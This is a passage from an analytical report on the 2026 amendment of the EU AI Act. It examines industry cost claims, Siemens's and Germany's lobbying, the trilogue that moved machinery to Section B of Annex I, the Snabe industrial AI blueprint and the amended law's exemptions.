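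Both camps had money at stake. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that, without a merger, testing companies could expect a steady stream of compulsory assessments, which is a fair point about TÜV and DEKRA but not about AlgorithmWatch or the unions. Some of the merger's supporters do not build machines. In BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU, the computer industry association CCIA and other technology lobbies endorsed the merger and asked for more time before companies must label AI-generated content.

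The objection is much weaker if only machinery moves, because that creates one additional set of AI rules rather than a dozen. But it still partly applies, because a machine with a radio link or a pressure vessel can fall under several product laws at once, and its manufacturer might then have to deal with both sections of Annex I.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

On 7 May, the association DIGITALEUROPE said in *AI omnibus* (2026) that moving machinery to Section B would spare a typical small or medium-sized firm "up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". It cited a study of technical standards.

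*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations, which had between 5 and about 4,000 staff and worked in fields from defence to publishing. Its passage on compliance costs reports separate estimates from different companies and does not add them up. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), added them up in a magazine article, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. She applied the total to a company with 50 workers and listed the three components in a note.

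| Component in Bonefeld-Dahl's note | Amount | What Kilian and colleagues report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual operating cost | €300,000 | Legal technology companies put their annual costs at €200,000 to €300,000 |
| Certification | More than €200,000 | One medical technology company's estimate |
| Personnel | €100,000 | AI providers expected to pay about this much a year for compliance staff |

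Kilian and colleagues attribute none of these amounts to a machine builder. Legal software is unrelated to the Machinery Regulation. Medical devices stayed in Section A, so the deal did not spare their makers the certification cost in the table. The sum also uses the top of the range for operating costs and adds staff costs, which the legal technology companies may well have already included.

A day before the article appeared, the association had explained the same total differently. A footnote in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter from dozens of industry associations, lists compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, certification at over €200,000, and 10 to 20 per cent of management time. The first two items come to a little over €300,000, so management time would have to account for nearly all the rest, which is a lot for a small company.

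A typical machine builder would not have paid anything like this, because its AI would not have been high-risk. For the few firms that did make high-risk systems, the main problem is calling the cost "duplicative", because the interviewed companies estimated the whole cost of complying with the AI Act and did not separate out the part that repeats other laws. In April, DIGITALEUROPE had assured critics that every high-risk obligation would remain. If so, a manufacturer still has to pay for testing, documentation and suitable data, and saves only on the overlap, so DIGITALEUROPE cannot count the whole cost as a saving.

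The study was written by people with interests on both sides. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association, whose members would pay for compliance, and runs CertifAI, a company that sells AI testing. Dominik Ebel also works at CertifAI, and Linda Jäck is at the policy institute of the investment firm General Catalyst. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study on the OECD's AI policy website, puts the cost of compliance for small and medium-sized firms at about €200,000 a year or more.

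Lower estimates are based on work done for the Commission. The Brussels think tank CEPS carried out the main cost study with two consultancies before the Commission proposed the AI Act. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. CEPS stressed that a company pays the full amount only if it has no such system. ZVEI quotes a Commission maximum of €319,000 for one high-risk product, but also a range of €23,850 to €40,400 for a company that can build on its existing systems. Many established machine builders are probably closer to the second case. ZVEI thinks the true costs are higher than either estimate, and it may be right, since both were made before the law was final and before anyone had complied with it.

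Even costs in the low range can matter because, as ZVEI points out, manufacturers sell industrial AI in much smaller numbers than consumer products. A fixed cost of €40,000 adds €20 to the price of each machine if the firm sells 2,000 of them, and €2,000 if it sells 20. For a builder of specialised machines, low sales volume is a better argument than the €600,000 figure.

ZVEI also repeated a much older number, a total cost of €30 billion over five years. It matches a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, which presented the estimate, also forecast that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. CEPS objected within months that the centre had misused its study. The centre had apparently applied a compliance cost of 17 per cent to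 all AI spending. CEPS had assumed that only about a tenth of AI systems would be high-risk, and that only companies that met none of the requirements already would face the full 17 per cent. Limiting the calculation to high-risk systems alone reduces the total to about €3 billion. DIGITALEUROPE was still citing the 20 per cent forecast in May 2026.

### Siemens and its billion euros

Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, threatened in a Bloomberg interview at the fair to prioritize the United States and China if the EU did not change its rules. According to the report, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules* (2026), most of Siemens's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden. Busch said he could not explain to shareholders why he was investing "in an environment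 where I'm being held back". He thought the Commission's proposed changes were too limited to help much.

Busch criticised the AI Act and the Data Act, which governs access to the data that connected products generate, for treating industrial AI like consumer applications. He also called it "complete nonsense" to treat machine data the same way as personal data, a complaint that an exemption from the AI Act would not have addressed.

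Siemens had other reasons to invest abroad, which would remain even if the EU repealed the AI Act. China has six million manufacturing companies, and its government is pushing them to adopt AI. A few weeks before the fair, Siemens held a summit in Beijing for more than 2,000 customers and partners, according to All About Industries' *Siemens relies on China for industrial artificial intelligence*. In the United States, Siemens can expect subsidies and strong demand from data centres, which it hopes to supply with components. The magazine also reports that Siemens had announced the billion as an investment "at home", so it is unclear how much Busch was proposing to move.

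The threat is also weak because the AI Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, wherever the provider develops them. A safety system that Siemens designed in Texas and sold to a factory in Bavaria would face the same requirements as one designed in Munich. Siemens could avoid them only by staying out of the European market. Rules can still influence where a company launches a product first, and executives may prefer to keep developers close to those early customers. That would hurt Europe, but less than the loss Busch described.

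Busch kept up his criticism after the amended law came into force. In trend.at's *Siemens-Chef warnt vor zu viel Regulierung bei KI* (2026), from the end of August, he complained that the EU might need two years to pass an AI Act or a Data Act, while AI models could go through six or eight generations in that time. In November he told the news agency dpa, in an interview that appeared in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Siemens-Chef zum KI-Wettkampf* (2026), that overregulation was still the biggest obstacle. When dpa asked what would help, he named two changes to EU law: better rules on data, so that manufacturers could use the data from their products and protect their trade secrets, and a genuine single market. He also said that industrial AI does not need huge subsidies because German companies will develop it themselves.

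### What holds factories back

Interviews with companies give some support to the complaint about overlapping laws, but rather less to the claim that the AI Act is the main obstacle. In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian (who also co-wrote the study of standards) and Costas (2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from business and civil society. They concluded that companies struggle most with overlaps between EU laws, and named the Machinery Regulation as one of the difficult cases. Most interviewees broadly favoured the AI Act.

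A representative of one participant, the German forklift maker Jungheinrich, said that technology always needs a framework to keep misuse under control, but complained about having to produce "20 or 50 required documents" and, worse, keep them up to date. Some companies said they deliberately limited or avoided high-risk AI, even when they lost business as a result, and several had noticed growing reluctance among customers. In the earlier study, a manufacturing company told Kilian and colleagues that it could document how it had developed its AI but did not know which methods of testing its performance would be acceptable. Clear standards would solve that problem whichever section of Annex I covered the machine.

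Hacker and colleagues favour rules tailored to each sector, so they agree with the industry associations more about the solution than about the problem. They chose participants to represent a range of views, and their sample is too small to show how many factories have abandoned a project because of the law, or how regulation compares as an obstacle with a shortage of skills, data or money.

Companies' unwillingness to share data is another obstacle. At the Beijing summit, Busch said some Chinese partners hesitated to hand over the factory data Siemens needed to train its models. All About Industries describes this as being as serious a problem for Siemens as European regulation. Busch's November list for the German government included labour and energy market reform, faster procedures and better training.

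In the Cisco survey that Edinger cites, European factories used AI slightly more often than factories worldwide. This is some evidence that EU law had not already stifled adoption. The survey cannot show how the high-risk rules would have affected adoption, because they did not yet apply.

### Danger at work and at home

BDI subtitled its February paper "Industrial AI must be viewed as an opportunity, not a risk". Bonefeld-Dahl wrote that there was no evidence of harm to justify tight oversight and that these sectors had raised no "red flags". This argument has some merit, because engineers usually install a machine in a known place for a known task, trained staff operate it, and safety law has governed such machines for decades. A chatbot, by contrast, may have millions of users, including children, and its developer can't foresee everything they will ask.

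The lack of recorded harm proves little, though, because the duty to report serious incidents with high-risk AI has not yet begun. Injuries from machines can also be severe, and workers cannot avoid a machine as easily as consumers can stop using a product. Kloepfel Consulting reports that the TÜV Association saw new risks where people work alongside machines and where AI makes wrong decisions by itself. In March the German Trade Union Confederation wrote to the labour minister that the merger would remove the AI Act's protection for workers who share their space with machines.

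KAN (2026) took a similar position to the unions in its response to the Commission's proposal, calling it crucial to maintain robust requirements in the AI Act for the protection of workers. Employers have seats on KAN alongside employees, federal and state governments and the accident insurers, so its position is harder to dismiss as one side's lobbying. KAN also opposed giving manufacturers of regulated products an extra year to comply.

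One of Bonefeld-Dahl's examples shows why safety AI in factories needs checking. Animals kept triggering the safety light barriers at a manufacturer's plant and stopping production at night. The company developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. She presents this as innovation lost to paperwork, and the shutdowns were no doubt expensive. But the camera was meant to keep the machine running in situations where the old barrier would have stopped it, so if it mistakes a crouching technician for an animal, the machine does not stop. A safety engineer should want evidence that the camera recognises all kinds of people. Some of the work she lists, such as a data protection impact assessment, comes mainly from the GDPR, and an exemption from the AI Act would not remove it.

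Machinery law hardly addresses the separate danger of staff surveillance. Software that rates workers or allocates shifts according to their behaviour can lead to someone losing their job without any physical injury. AI that controls the supply of gas, water or electricity can harm people far outside the plant. Both uses are industrial in the ordinary sense. The associations' plan for Annex I left them in the high-risk class because they belong to Annex III, but Merz's wording did not distinguish them from other industrial AI.

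The boundary between industrial and consumer AI is a poor guide to risk. A film recommender is a consumer product that can hardly injure anyone, but someone could lose a hand if the vision system on a metal press fails. The AI Act's own boundary also has flaws. For example, it treats a safety model sold separately differently from the same model built into a robot. But it does at least depend on what happens when the AI fails. Moving the Machinery Regulation to Section B would not separate factories from homes, because the regulation also covers garden machines such as robot lawnmowers, which would move along with welding robots.

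## The negotiations in Brussels and Germany's later demands

The parties that govern Germany wanted to soften the AI Act before Merz became chancellor. In March 2025, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats discussed making it more "innovation-friendly" in coalition talks, according to a leaked memo described in Sifted's *German startups rally behind new government’s bid to water down AI Act* (2025). German AI start-ups supported them.

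By the autumn this was government policy. Germany submitted a position paper on 23 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. On the eve of the proposal, Euronews (2025) quoted the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, as favouring a delay and a "learn-by-mistakes" approach. He wanted companies to build their products first and then make sure they were safe, rather than rule out every risk in advance. His remarks do not make clear whether that check should come before or after the sale. Machinery law requires it before, so if Wildberger meant after, he was asking for a much bigger change than anything in the omnibus.

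Germany commented on the proposal in January and again in February. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document dated 5 March, collects the views of 21 governments. Germany called its views preliminary. Ireland's entry mentions another German suggestion, to give governments more time to set up their national supervisors or to hold off legal action against those that were late, as Germany was. Denmark wrote that a targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main aim of the omnibus, and Finland opposed additions that might delay it.

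The best-known step that winter came in February, when ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, jointly asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Digital Watch found this surprising because the act already dealt with the overlap. However, the act did so only by letting firms combine the paperwork, and a government could reasonably want more clarity than that. The ten countries were still asking for much less than an exemption for industrial AI.

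The larger demands came from the European Parliament. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group that includes Merz's CDU, wanted to move every industrial sector to a lighter regime. The liberal group, Renew, favoured broad exemptions for industrial AI and for AI that businesses sell to each other. The European Conservatives and Reformers wanted lighter rules for systems unrelated to safety. According to Digital Watch, the three groups together came close to a majority.

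### Which side wanted the merger

Parliament and the Council had both adopted their negotiating positions by the end of March. Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B. As Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, the checks in each product law would then become the main route to compliance, and those laws would incorporate the AI Act's requirements. The Council wanted manufacturers to continue complying with the AI Act's high-risk requirements, with as little burden as possible.

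Documents from both sides of the dispute show that Parliament, not the Council, supported the merger. The joint industry statement of 13 April that BSA published backed "the Parliament's amendment to move Section A of Annex I into Section B". Three governments that opposed the merger urged the Council's Presidency to uphold the Council's mandate. Some accounts reverse these positions, perhaps because Germany, though a Council member, loudly supported the merger and so was closer to Parliament on this point.

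The two sides agreed on most other points. A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI*, a law firm's comparison of the positions, shows that both had rejected the Commission's proposal to make the start of the high-risk rules conditional and had chosen the same fixed dates instead: 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The postponement was therefore almost certain before Merz went to Hannover, and it was worth more to most affected firms than any change to Annex I. By 20 April the negotiators had also settled staff training in AI, the use of sensitive data to detect bias, and the registration of systems that their providers do not consider high-risk, according to MLex's *EU governments, lawmakers have agreed on less controversial AI law changes* (2026). The main open questions were industrial AI and the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which generate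 fake nude images of real people.

### The objection from Denmark, Slovenia and Spain

*Simplification Without Deregulation*, a non-paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, makes the fullest case against the merger from within the Council. A non-paper is the EU's term for an informal document that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. This one is undated, but its appeal to uphold the Council's mandate places it in the weeks of the trilogue.

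The three governments argued first that Sections A and B rest on different kinds of supervision. Under most Section A laws, the manufacturer remains fully responsible, and testing bodies check products against harmonised standards. Under Section B laws, such as the one on civil aviation, a public authority typically authorises the product before it reaches the market. Moving a law from one section to the other therefore takes more than editing an annex. The argument is strong for machinery, because no authority approves a new press or robot the way one approves an aircraft. If machinery moved to Section B, it would lose the AI Act's checks without gaining the official scrutiny that makes Section B defensible.

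The governments then listed duties that Section B does not reproduce: quality management, importers' obligations, registration in the EU database, transparency, incident reporting and monitoring after the sale. They said these would "simply cease to apply" to any product moved there, which was correct under the text of the original act.

Their third argument was that splitting the requirements among product laws would mean starting work on standards again, with a separate mandate and timetable for each law. The European standards bodies were already preparing general AI standards that a provider in any sector could use, and the one on quality management had reached public consultation. The governments pointed out the irony that the Commission had proposed the omnibus partly because the general standards were late.

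They also opposed a compromise under discussion, a broad *lex specialis* clause that would give product laws precedence wherever they pursued "the same objectives" as the AI Act. The machine builders' association had suggested a narrower version as its fallback. The governments wrote that two laws can both aim at safe products and still require very different things, and that without a test of equivalence companies would look for the easiest route.

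The governments overstated this point when they claimed that machinery law was not designed to deal with attacks on AI systems, since the Machinery Regulation has rules against tampering. The paper's annex also covers less than they promised. They announced a comparison of the two laws on training data, attacks, human oversight and incidents, but the table compares only quality management systems. It still contains useful evidence, for example that the AI Act requires a quality system to cover the whole life of the data, while the machinery rules have no provisions on the subject. After a sale, machinery law requires a register of complaints, while the AI Act requires a monitoring system.

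The signatories offered four alternatives:

- precise amendments to remove duplications that someone had actually identified
- a single application and a single assessment under both laws
- "bridge" standards to settle when a product law needs supplementing with AI requirements
- joint guidelines from the Commission, its AI Office and the authorities for each sector, with one set of documents

A machine builder who mainly wanted to avoid duplicate tests could have accepted most of this, but it would not have satisfied one who wanted to be free of the training data rules.

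A longer list of objecting states also circulates, adding Austria, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania and Slovakia, but only Denmark, Slovenia and Spain signed the published paper. The other seven may well have agreed, as opposition in the Council was certainly wider than three countries. Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament* cites a Council working document in which several states strongly opposed the merger. Even all ten could not have blocked a law by themselves, because they have roughly 29 per cent of the EU's population and a blocking minority needs more than 35 per cent.

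Spain was consistent in joining both the February call by ten countries and the non-paper. In February it asked for a clearer relationship between two laws and for more time, and the non-paper also supports clarification. Spain did not ask in either document for machinery to leave Section A. Merz went beyond the February call, so Spain could oppose him despite having signed it.

### From Hannover to the deal of 7 May

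The Council had begun looking for a compromise before Merz spoke. By 16 April it had made a new proposal on industrial AI, and Parliament's negotiators, who thought it did not go far enough, had set out their own arguments in an unofficial paper. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that two days after the speech, Cyprus, which held the Council's rotating Presidency, put forward four graduated options for how far governments might move towards Parliament's position.

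The member states' ambassadors met on 22 April. According to Table.Media, they rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and knowingly headed for an open conflict with Parliament. Its report carried a picture of the Siemens stand in Hannover, with a caption recalling Merz's promise. *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) was slightly less stark, reporting that governments largely opposed putting AI rules into sectoral laws but were willing to adjust the classification of risks. That willingness mattered because narrowing the definition of a safety component is another way to take factory software out of the strict rules, and the final law uses it. However, most governments rejected Merz's position on moving the rules into sectoral laws within three days of his announcing it.

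Merz did not have his whole coalition behind him either, and other governments could see that he spoke only for the larger part of it. Before the negotiations, Social Democratic lawmakers wrote to urge German members of the European Parliament to vote against changes that would weaken the act's framework. They feared inconsistent rules and less protection, above all for consumers, according to CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules*, which summarises a report by the news site Euractiv. The German Trade Union Confederation had sent its own warning to the labour minister, a Social Democrat, on 23 March (the date given by DIGITALEUROPE).

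The trilogue on 28 April lasted about twelve hours and ended without a deal. Koever (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, attributes the failure to a dispute over how to treat high-risk AI in industries that already have their own safety rules. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels* also mentions the nudifier ban. Table.Media reported that Parliament's side blamed the Council for refusing to compromise.

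The dispute also divided Parliament and the Council internally. CADE's *EU legislators fail to agree on delay to AI Act*, based on a Politico report, puts the EPP and Germany on one side, and other political groups and several governments on the other. IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* reports that Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had steered the original AI Act through Parliament, opposed the amendment Parliament had adopted. He warned that it would split the act into "twelve separate compliance logics" and wanted to explore alternatives with the Council. In the same article, Greens accused the EPP of delaying the negotiations through its alliance with parties further to the right, while a Siemens spokesperson insisted that the reform must deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation".

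Early reports disagreed on when the talks would resume. heise online, citing Politico, wrote that they were off indefinitely, but Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) said they would resume in May. Both sides had a strong reason to return, because without a new law the high-risk rules for Annex III uses would begin on 2 August, which hardly anyone in the negotiations wanted.

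The negotiators met again on 6 May and argued about industrial AI through the night. They emerged with an agreement at 4:39 a.m. on 7 May, according to Table.Media. Parliament did not get the merger it wanted, but the agreement moved machinery out of Section A, the part of the act where the high-risk requirements apply directly, and gave the Commission the power to add AI requirements under machinery law. Medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products stayed in Section A, with a procedure for dealing with overlaps later.

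Bracy collected the first reactions in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Arba Kokalari, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the agreement proved that "politics can move just as quickly as technology". The technology lobby CCIA called the postponement the "bare minimum" and the deal as a whole a missed opportunity. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the outcome for machinery but was disappointed for the makers of medical devices. The consumer organisation BEUC thought the law would remove critical systems from the rules and let the Commission weaken other safeguards later. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the CDU politician Axel Voss in the European Parliament, welcomed the deal but said its "minor steps" would not solve the structural problems of EU digital law.

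Formal approval was quick by EU standards. Parliament voted on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have begun to apply.

### How much difference Merz made

Some evidence does suggest that Germany, if not Merz personally, changed the result. Bracy writes that Germany "pushed hard" to limit what the act demands of industry. The ambassadors refused concessions on 22 April, and fifteen days later the Council accepted that machinery could move. The law's title also changed. The draft in the early March working document amends two regulations, the AI Act and the one on civil aviation. The version that went to the Council for adoption, contained in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI*,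 also amends the Machinery Regulation. The Council's text therefore gained its machinery provisions some time after the governments' February comments, in the months when Germany was pressing for them.

The choice of machinery also fits German interests. Parliament had asked for all twelve product laws to move. Makers of medical devices had also lobbied for the change and could point to a shortage of testing bodies, but they got much less than machinery makers. Pressure from Parliament alone does not easily explain this difference.

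But much of this would probably have happened without the speech. Parliament had adopted its position in March, and the Council had made an offer on industrial AI by 16 April, three days before Merz spoke. One side wanted to move twelve laws and the other none, so a deal covering one or two was the obvious compromise. Ten governments had already singled out machinery in February. The approach of 2 August also made everyone more willing to settle.

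The Reuters report on the deal, reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, credits companies rather than Merz with the exclusion of machinery. It says lawmakers made the change after calls from businesses such as Siemens and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines. ASML's involvement suggests that the demand was not purely German, although the Netherlands is on the longer list of objectors. But companies and governments often push for the same thing together, and Siemens had Merz's attention in Hannover.

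Bracy quotes the Hannover pledge directly after describing Germany's efforts, which makes the two look closely connected. But the article doesn't describe any call, letter or vote by which Merz changed another government's position between 19 April and 7 May. He may have done so in private, as heads of government often do, and a public promise from the chancellor can make German officials negotiate harder. Judging by the public record, it is most likely that steady German pressure since October 2025 helped decide which sector would benefit, and that the speech added publicity and perhaps some urgency to a campaign already well under way.

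### What Merz said after the deal

On 6 May, just before the decisive trilogue began, Merz spoke to North Rhine-Westphalian employers in Düsseldorf. In the *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim NRW-Unternehmertag* (2026), he described Germany's competitiveness problems as above all problems of price, and he discussed social contributions, company taxes and energy before bureaucracy. This order suggests that the AI Act was a smaller part of his economic agenda than the attention it received that spring implied. He also announced a cabinet meeting on 15 July at which ministers would repeal rules instead of making new ones. The government had collected more than 20,000 suggestions from the public and was using AI to evaluate them.

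Two weeks later, on 20 May, Merz addressed the Berlin summit of ZVEI, where Daniel Hager had recently succeeded Gunther Kegel as president. In the *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie (ZVEI)* (2026), Merz thanked Hager for raising the matter and said it had been important to him that Germany had pressed, in the AI omnibus, to largely exempt machines from the AI Act ("Maschinen vom AI Act weitgehend auszunehmen").

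Merz's wording differed from his Hannover speech in three ways. He referred to "machines", a category the law does recognise, instead of "industrial AI". He used the verb "ausnehmen" (to exempt), which he had avoided in April, and said "weitgehend" (largely) instead of "if possible". Merz could be more exact because he was describing a deal he already knew. He was also presenting a narrower result as what Germany had wanted from the start, without mentioning that his pledge had covered industrial AI as a whole. He claimed only that Germany had pressed for the exemption, which is true, and left his listeners to infer that it had been granted.

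He went further in the next sentence, saying that Germany could now fully exploit the opportunities of AI in this sector. That claim is hard to support, because neither Parliament nor the Council had yet approved the deal, the high-risk rules had never applied to a machine, and most AI in machines would have fallen outside them anyway.

Merz's new demands to the ZVEI audience concerned data and the single market, not further changes to the AI Act. He said Germans should talk more about data security and less about data protection, so that medium-sized companies could make better use of their data. He recalled that Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, had told him at Davos that Germans did not know the potential of those data. Merz had already offered at the fair on 20 April to change the GDPR if necessary, and the Commission had already proposed looser data protection rules in its wider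 digital package. He also wanted a deeper single market, with easier access to capital for start-ups and a new European company form, "EU Inc.", available from 1 January 2027.

The next chance to remove the rest of industrial AI from the act is probably the Commission's "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together. The Commission planned it to accompany the omnibus in November 2025, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euronews that another round of simplification would follow. Digital Watch expected the broader revisions to industrial AI rules to return in the fitness check, and Zenner's remark about structural problems supports that expectation.

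### The industrial AI blueprint of November 2026

On 3 June, between the deal and the final votes, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence. Eunews (2026) describes the job as advising von der Leyen and Virkkunen and writing a report on industrial AI. Snabe, a Dane with 25 years in the technology industry, is also the chairman of Siemens.

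That drew immediate criticism. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict-of-interest fire* (Stan, 2026) reported complaints that the Commission was handing influence over policy to industry lobbyists, weeks after Siemens had helped to roll back the AI Act. The conflict is plain, because Siemens sells industrial AI, its chief executive had threatened to take investment elsewhere, and its chairman would now advise the Commission on the same subject. Snabe knows the industry, and an envoy cannot change a law, but the Commission could have found someone with experience of factories and no seat on the board of a company that had just lobbied it.

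Snabe presented the first results to von der Leyen on 30 November. The document is the envoy's own blueprint, and The News International's *EU unveils 'industrial AI blueprint' to lead global race* (2026) correctly describes it as a non-binding roadmap. The Commission has said only that it will review the recommendations. The German digital association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the document and asked for concrete implementation, but overstated its official status by calling it a draft EU strategy. Snabe had planned to deliver the report in March 2027 and brought the first part forward because AI was advancing so fast, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026).

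The blueprint proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within twelve months. It covers six sectors, among them advanced manufacturing and robotics, and names simplified rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing as ways to speed up progress. The first two are close to what Merz and Siemens had been asking for all year. It is unclear whether the third would help manufacturers. According to the summary in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026), Snabe calls for "faster certification", which would relieve manufacturers who have to wait for a testing body. But certifying the AI models themselves might either give a machine builder some assurance about a model bought from someone else or add a new procedure to the existing ones.

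Von der Leyen welcomed the blueprint and said European innovation had to reach hospitals, factories and farms "in months". She did not announce a proposal to amend the AI Act again. If the Commission does turn "simplified rules" into such a proposal, Germany will have to win over many of the governments that refused the merger in April, and this time they may not face a deadline as close as 2 August.

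## What the amended law exempts

The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, stops the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to machines and requires the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law. It also narrows the definition of a safety component, postpones the high-risk rules for every sector, and creates a separate form of relief for medical devices, toys, lifts and the other products that stayed in Section A. It does not use the term "industrial AI". The law is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

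A manufacturer has to read both the articles and the recitals to see what the amended law exempts. The recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start that give the lawmakers' reasons, and only the articles are binding. The recitals are inconsistent about whether double regulation existed, so both sides in the spring's dispute can quote the final law in their favour. According to recital 37, the AI Act adds to the product laws "without duplicating them", but according to recital 42, applying it to machines alongside the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

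### Machines in Section B

The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, deletes the old Machinery Directive, the first entry in Section A of Annex I, and adds the Machinery Regulation at the end of Section B. Eleven product laws remain in Section A.

Article 2(2) lists the parts of the AI Act that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. The amended list consists of the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new Article 60a on testing, and the closing articles on transition periods, reviews and changes to other laws. It leaves out Articles 9 to 15, which cover risk management, training data, human oversight and other requirements. It also leaves out the AI Act's fines, which can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for a provider that breaks the high-risk rules. Under machinery law, each member state sets its own penalties.

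Article 2(2) covers only AI that is high-risk because of the product it belongs to. A chatbot on a machine's control panel must still make clear that it is a chatbot, and the bans still apply to it. On a literal reading, though, the high-risk safety components of machines are now exempt from the bans, as those of cars already were.

A more realistic problem arises with a camera system that stops a robot when someone comes near and also records how fast each employee works. The system is a safety component, but it also monitors staff, a use that Annex III covers. For Section A products, a new paragraph in Article 43(3) determines which assessment procedure applies in such cases. Section B products have no equivalent provision, so a manufacturer might argue that Article 2(2) exempts the whole system from the act. The better reading is probably that each function keeps its own rules, because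 otherwise an employer could avoid the rules on monitoring staff by buying a system that also has a safety stop.

The move also restricts machine builders' access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new AI. Every member state must have one running by 2 August 2027, but high-risk AI in Section B products gets access only once the product's own law contains the AI requirements. Article 60a partly makes up for this by letting each government decide whether to allow tests of such systems in real-world conditions.

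### What the Commission has to add to machinery law

Article 3 of the amending law requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. That annex contains the essential health and safety requirements for machines and has nothing to do with Annex III of the AI Act. The additions must reflect the "relevant" requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act and of four more articles:

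- Article 17, on quality management
- Article 19, on keeping the logs that a system generates
- Article 72, on monitoring a system after its sale
- Article 73, on reporting serious incidents

They must apply by 2 August 2028, and they concern only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

This meets part of the objection from Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, which had warned that quality management, incident reporting and monitoring would no longer apply to products in Section B. The list includes all three duties. It omits registration in the EU database and the AI Act's duties for importers, though machinery law has its own rules for importers.

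A more important omission is Article 26, which sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems, such as assigning competent people to oversee a system and telling workers and their representatives before introducing it. These duties have no obvious place in the Machinery Regulation, which is mainly about making and selling machines. Unless lawmakers restore them, they no longer apply to the safety camera. German works councils already have a right to information about AI in the workplace, so the loss will probably matter more in countries where employees have weaker rights.

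The Commission has some freedom in setting the sectoral requirements. Parliament had wanted a rule that they "shall not go beyond" the AI Act, but the final text has no such limit. It requires a level of protection "consistent with" the act, which should rule out much weaker requirements and perhaps much stricter ones. The Commission may add only health and safety requirements, so it can address a detector that misses workers with dark skin, but probably not discrimination that puts nobody at risk of injury. Few safety components would discriminate in that way.

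The drafting is also a problem, because the annex covers how manufacturers must design and build machines, whereas incident reporting happens after a machine is sold. EUROGIP, the French accident prevention body, reads the law as reorganising the obligations rather than eliminating them, and says its effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

To meet the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act on machinery by about the start of April 2028, because Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that to four. Adopting it that late would leave manufacturers almost no time to prepare. If they need a year to implement a standard, as the Federation of German Industries estimates, the Commission should finish by the summer of 2027.

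### The new dates

| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in Section A products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements for high-risk AI in machines | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under machinery law |
| Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on AI | 20 January 2027 | Unchanged |

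Article 111(2) still exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Under Recital 39, this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the start date may go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

Machine builders may not benefit from Article 111(2), because it gives relief from the AI Act's duties and theirs will come from the Machinery Regulation. EU product law normally applies to each unit on the day it is first sold. Unless the Commission adds a similar transition period, a company might have to adapt an old, unchanged model of safety camera in August 2028, while the maker of a hospital scanner could keep selling its old model unchanged. The associations that lobbied for Section B probably did not want this outcome.

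### The narrower safety component

Like the original definition, the amended Article 3(14) tests whether a component fulfils a safety function and whether its failure would be dangerous. However, a component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property.

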